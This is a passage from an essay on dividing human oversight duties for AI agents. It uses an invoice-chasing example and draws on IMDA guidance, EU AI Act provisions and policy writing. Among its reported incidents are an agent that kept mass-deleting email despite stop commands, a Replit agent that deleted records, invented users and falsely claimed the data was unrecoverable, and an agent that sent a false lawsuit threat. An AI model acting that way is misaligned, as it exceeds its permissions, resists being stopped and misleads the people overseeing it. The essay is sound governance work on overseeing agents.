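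Giving duties to whoever knows most avoids that problem, but it rewards people for staying ignorant. An owner who had never read about the mistakes agents make would have fewer duties than one who had. And people who know about a danger can't always do anything about it. An engineer who has seen the model bluff may have no power to delay its release.

The knowledge rule therefore needs a duty to find out and a duty to tell. Porter thinks the people who design and approve a system owe its users accurate, accessible information about its limits and the settings it is meant for. Users have a duty to stay within those limits. A clear warning can give an operator a new duty, because it supplies the information she lacked. A warning that the agent "may make mistakes" hardly does that, since she still wouldn't know where to look for them.

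The remaining candidate is whoever chose to delegate. The kitchen firm's owner freely chose to use an agent, and she could always have performed the duty of sending the reminders herself. But some people delegate because they are told to. Kida Huang writes in Tech Policy Press that Amazon set its engineers a target of doing at least 80% of each week's work with its AI coding tool. Some weeks later, the tool wiped a cloud environment to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage. An engineer working to that target had much less choice about delegating than whoever set it.

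These rules conflict less than they seem to, because one person can make sure a duty gets done while another does it. Choice and benefit are good reasons to make someone responsible for ensuring the duty gets done, while cost and knowledge help decide who should do it. The supplier's manager chose to use the agent, so he must make sure somebody checks its statements to customers about lawsuits. He can give the checking to the clerk if she has enough time, a list of current lawsuits and the power to hold back an email.

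If nobody can check part of a job, the operator should not give that part to the agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly proposes delegating a task only if someone can verify the result precisely, and splitting any other task until each piece can be verified.

### If the operator checks nothing

Under blanket deference, the operator must decide carefully whether to delegate, what the agent can access, and how to stop it and undo its actions.

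The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, describes how one company decided what to delegate to an agent. Dayos, which builds agents for office work, wanted one to handle its own IT requests. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

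About 60% of requests, such as password resets, were minor and fully reversible, so the agent handles them without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection afterwards. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't touch the last 10%, which includes security changes.

By this method, the kitchen firm's owner could safely let her agent look up invoices, but she probably shouldn't have practised blanket deference over the emails. IMDA counts sending communications as irreversible and suggests that a person approve such actions. Tomašev and colleagues also contrast drafting an email, which is reversible, with sending one.

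A firm can easily follow that advice with forty emails, but IMDA accepts that constant human oversight becomes impractical at scale. A firm with forty thousand could let its agent send a fixed text, with the name, amount and due date filled in from the accounts, and hold back anything else, so the agent couldn't add a threat. IMDA similarly prefers limits that software enforces to limits that the agent reads in its instructions.

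An operator must be able to stop an agent without the agent's cooperation. Huang describes a researcher at Meta whose agent began mass-deleting her email. She sent it stop commands from her phone, but it carried on until she ended the process by hand. The kitchen firm's owner should know how to cut off her agent's access to the firm's email, and should try it once before she needs to. She also needs a record of what the agent sent and to whom, so that she can find and retract any threat it made.

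The developer has the most to do in this case, since the operator relies on it for everything she doesn't check. It has to provide a working switch, keep the agent's access narrow unless the operator widens it, and be honest about the jobs the agent does badly, because she can't decide sensibly whether to defer to the agent if the developer has told her only about its successes.

### If the operator checks some of it

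When the clerk reviews only some of the emails, her duty covers the ones she reads. Her manager must choose which ones she reviews and make sure she can handle them.

Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a "span of control", the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively, and ask how many agents one person can reliably oversee. If the clerk takes four minutes to check an email against the accounts, she can check 105 in a seven-hour day. If the agent writes 400 a day, the manager can hire three more clerks, slow the agent down, or use a filter that sends her only the riskier emails. If he does none of these, he still has the duty to check the rest.

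IMDA suggests checking whether reviewers are coping by measuring how often they reject or change what the agent proposes, and how quickly they respond. A very low rejection rate may mean that they are approving things without reading them, or that the agent is good. If four emails in 400 are harmful, a clerk who reads 60 a day perfectly will reject about three a week. If she rejects none, her manager can't tell whether she has stopped reading or the agent has improved. He would learn more by planting a few false drafts, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands in its study, and counting how many she catches. He should tell her that he does this, but not when.

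A reviewer also needs to be able to say no. Tomašev and colleagues mention the "authority gradient", a term from aviation for differences in rank or experience so large that people stop speaking up. A new clerk might notice a doubtful threat in an email and let it through because the sales director wants the money by Friday. Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, argues in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* that an agent's owner must have the right to pause it without penalty from the owner's institution. The clerk needs the same right to hold back the emails she reviews.

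The system also needs a rule for when the approver is off sick. IMDA recommends that it refuse an action if the people who should approve it are unreachable. An agent that instead sends each draft after an hour unless someone objects treats the approver's absence as consent. Sending a reminder late does the supplier very little harm compared with sending one that nobody has approved.

The developer decides what the reviewer sees, and a reviewer such as a clerk could not build the approval features herself. For example, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complicated commands in plain language, including any side effects. It can also ask for approval again when a command resembles one the user has already allowed but looks riskier.

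Huang objects that such tools still request approval for single operations, so a record can contain forty-seven approvals without showing the operations' combined effect. He notes that the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of some systems but doesn't specify whether the overseer should review steps or outcomes. The developer ought to show the combined effect, because the reviewer can't be expected to work it out in four minutes.

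### If the operator writes the instructions

An operator who relies on spec-writing has to think about shortcuts, test the instructions and revise them.

Huang suggests that if nobody can formally specify the expected outcome, the instruction has granted the agent "a license" instead of defining a task. This test is useful for catching vague requests, but the kitchen firm's owner could pass it and still get the false threat. "All forty invoices paid by the 30th" is a precise outcome, and a bakery that pays because it is frightened counts towards it. Tomašev and colleagues allow for this by saying that when the method matters as much as the result, someone must monitor the process as well.

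So she also has to rule out some ways of collecting payment. She could find them by imagining a dishonest debt collector on commission. He would lie about lawsuits, give discounts at the firm's expense, pester people at night, and perhaps tamper with the accounts. Ten minutes of this exercise would have produced better instructions than the half page she wrote.

IMDA recommends testing whether an agent follows its rules and asks for approval when it should, as well as whether it completes the task. The owner could invent two customers, using email addresses she controls, one who disputes the bill and one who refuses to pay, and see what the agent writes to them. If the replies look fine, she could use it on five real customers before the other thirty-five. She should revise the instructions whenever the agent does something unexpected.

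Rewording an agent's instructions is sometimes not enough. Huang recounts how an investor building a database with Replit's coding agent wrote his key limits in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, made up four thousand users, and wrongly told him that the data couldn't be recovered. An owner who doesn't want her agent to alter the accounts should give it read-only access to them.

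But the operator can't make the agent remember her instructions. The Meta researcher had told her agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, but according to Huang, its memory system dropped the instruction. The developer has a duty to keep limits in force throughout a long job and to train the agent to question unclear requests. Tomašev and colleagues compare an agent's readiness to comply to the "zone of indifference" in which employees carry out orders without thinking, and want agents to stop complying automatically when a request is ambiguous enough to need a human's answer.

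### Every duty in the invoice case

Most operators mix the three ways of delegating, so they need some of the duties that go with each. The table shows who should hold these duties at the kitchen firm, where the owner does everything, and at the restaurant supplier, where a manager set up the agent and a clerk reviews its emails.

| Duty | Kitchen firm | Restaurant supplier | Developer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
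| Decide whether an agent should do the job | Owner | Manager | Disclose which jobs the agent does badly |
| Limit what the agent can reach | Owner | Manager | Keep access narrow by default |
| Rule out foreseeable shortcuts | Owner | Manager, and the clerk for how she words the day's tasks | Train the model to keep to limits and to ask |
| Test before real customers are involved | Owner, with a few invented customers | Manager, with a larger set | Test thousands of cases and publish the failures |
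| Check claims about lawsuits | Owner, for all of them | Clerk, for the emails she has time to read; manager, for the selection and the rest | Hold such emails for approval and show the facts behind them |
| Stop the agent | Owner | Clerk or manager | Provide a switch that works without the agent's cooperation |
| Put mistakes right | Owner, by retracting the threat, apologising and paying the lawyer's fee | Manager | Help to explain the mistake, and bear the cost if its training or warnings were at fault |
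| Learn from mistakes | Owner, by revising the instructions and telling the developer | Manager | Correct the model and warn other customers |

The owner has many oversight duties for someone whose job is repairing kitchens, but most of them take minutes. Limiting the agent's access is the duty she is most likely to lack the knowledge for. If it takes an engineer to stop the agent from editing the accounts, she can't fairly be expected to do it, and the developer should have set that limit.

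The developer may not carry out its duties. IMDA advises firms to demand disclosures and security features from their suppliers and, if they don't get them, to choose another supplier or limit what the agent does. A bank can make such demands, but a firm with one owner has to take what is on sale. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents which skip expensive checks can undercut those that don't, and that safety could become a luxury good. They propose "safety floors", which are compulsory checks on certain kinds of task, such as payments. A rule that a person must confirm any claim about legal action before an agent sends it would cost little and would have protected the bakery.

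### Whose name goes on the duty?

Schiavi's proposal, "authorized agency", starts from the case of MJ Rathbun, whose operator is still anonymous. Every agent would have an "authority envelope" that sets out what it may do, to whom and with what data. A publicly named "human-of-record" would authorise the envelope and remain answerable even if the agent acted outside it. Schiavi wants to prevent "responsibility laundering", in which people avoid responsibility by saying that the agent did it.

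Shambaugh would certainly have been better off with a name. But when a careful owner's agent bluffs because of how the developer trained it, the person who authorised the envelope may know less about the cause than anyone at the developer. Schiavi would trace each act back by asking who authorised it, who could have prevented it and who must be responsible afterwards. He expects the same person to be the answer to all three questions, but often it is the developer who could have prevented the act.

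Porter would name more people. She suggests requiring the final decision-makers at the developer, the regulator and the organisation using the system to identify themselves and document how they decided, though individual lay users would be exempt from the documentation. This gives the bakery a better chance of learning why the model bluffs, but it might have to ask all three. The two proposals could work together if the human-of-record answered first, much as in Kiener's idea of taking responsibility, and could then get answers from the others.

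A company might still name its most junior employee as the overseer. Schiavi guards against this by requiring that the named person have real authority, though he doesn't mention whether they have time for the job. IMDA holds that organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them "remain accountable" for what the agents do. That seems right for the supplier but is too simple for the clerk, whose accountability depends on whether she could have done her job. Most of IMDA's later recommendations would make it more likely that she could.

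IMDA also divides the duties within an organisation. Leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and monitor them, security teams look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report problems. At the kitchen firm, the owner has all of these duties.

It is harder to name who holds each duty when agents hire other agents. Suppose the invoice agent asks a second agent to trace a customer who has moved, and the second asks a third. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that anyone could reasonably expect the owner to audit the third. They propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. On the prevailing view, software can't accept liability, so the company that supplies the agent would have to. That would be fair, since the company built the agent that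 picks the subcontractors and the owner has probably never heard of them.

### The duties in European law

The EU's AI Act already contains a version of the condition about time, authority and information, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 26, as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer (an organisation that uses such a system) must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. Time isn't among the listed requirements, though a court might count it as support.

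The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and, where it controls the logs, keep them for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities, which an operator can do without understanding why the model went wrong.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and late national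 arrangements. It is reasonable to explain how to perform a duty before enforcing it, but the delay leaves people who apply for jobs through such systems without this protection for longer.

When the duties start, they probably won't cover an invoice agent. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system can count as stand-alone high-risk only if its intended purpose matches a use listed in an annex to the Act. Chasing a bakery for an unpaid bill isn't a listed use. The Act would cover the hiring system in Walton's example because recruitment is listed, and appointing a recruiter to oversee the system wouldn't take it out of the high-risk category.

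Developers of high-risk agents may have trouble complying with the Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that an agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements, and that a provider should begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. If customers can connect the agent to almost anything, the provider would need their help with this inventory, since only the kitchen firm, for example, knows that it has connected the agent to its accounts and forty customers.

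If the kitchen firm were in the EU, it would already have a duty under the Act concerning AI literacy, which applies to deployers of any AI system. Until July 2026, a deployer had to ensure that its staff were AI-literate. Now it has to take measures to support the development of their AI literacy, because lawmakers thought the stricter duty was too heavy, especially for smaller businesses. The change is considerate, but the literacy duty might have helped the owner more than any other. An hour learning what agents get wrong could have been enough to make her add the instruction "state only facts that are in the accounts".
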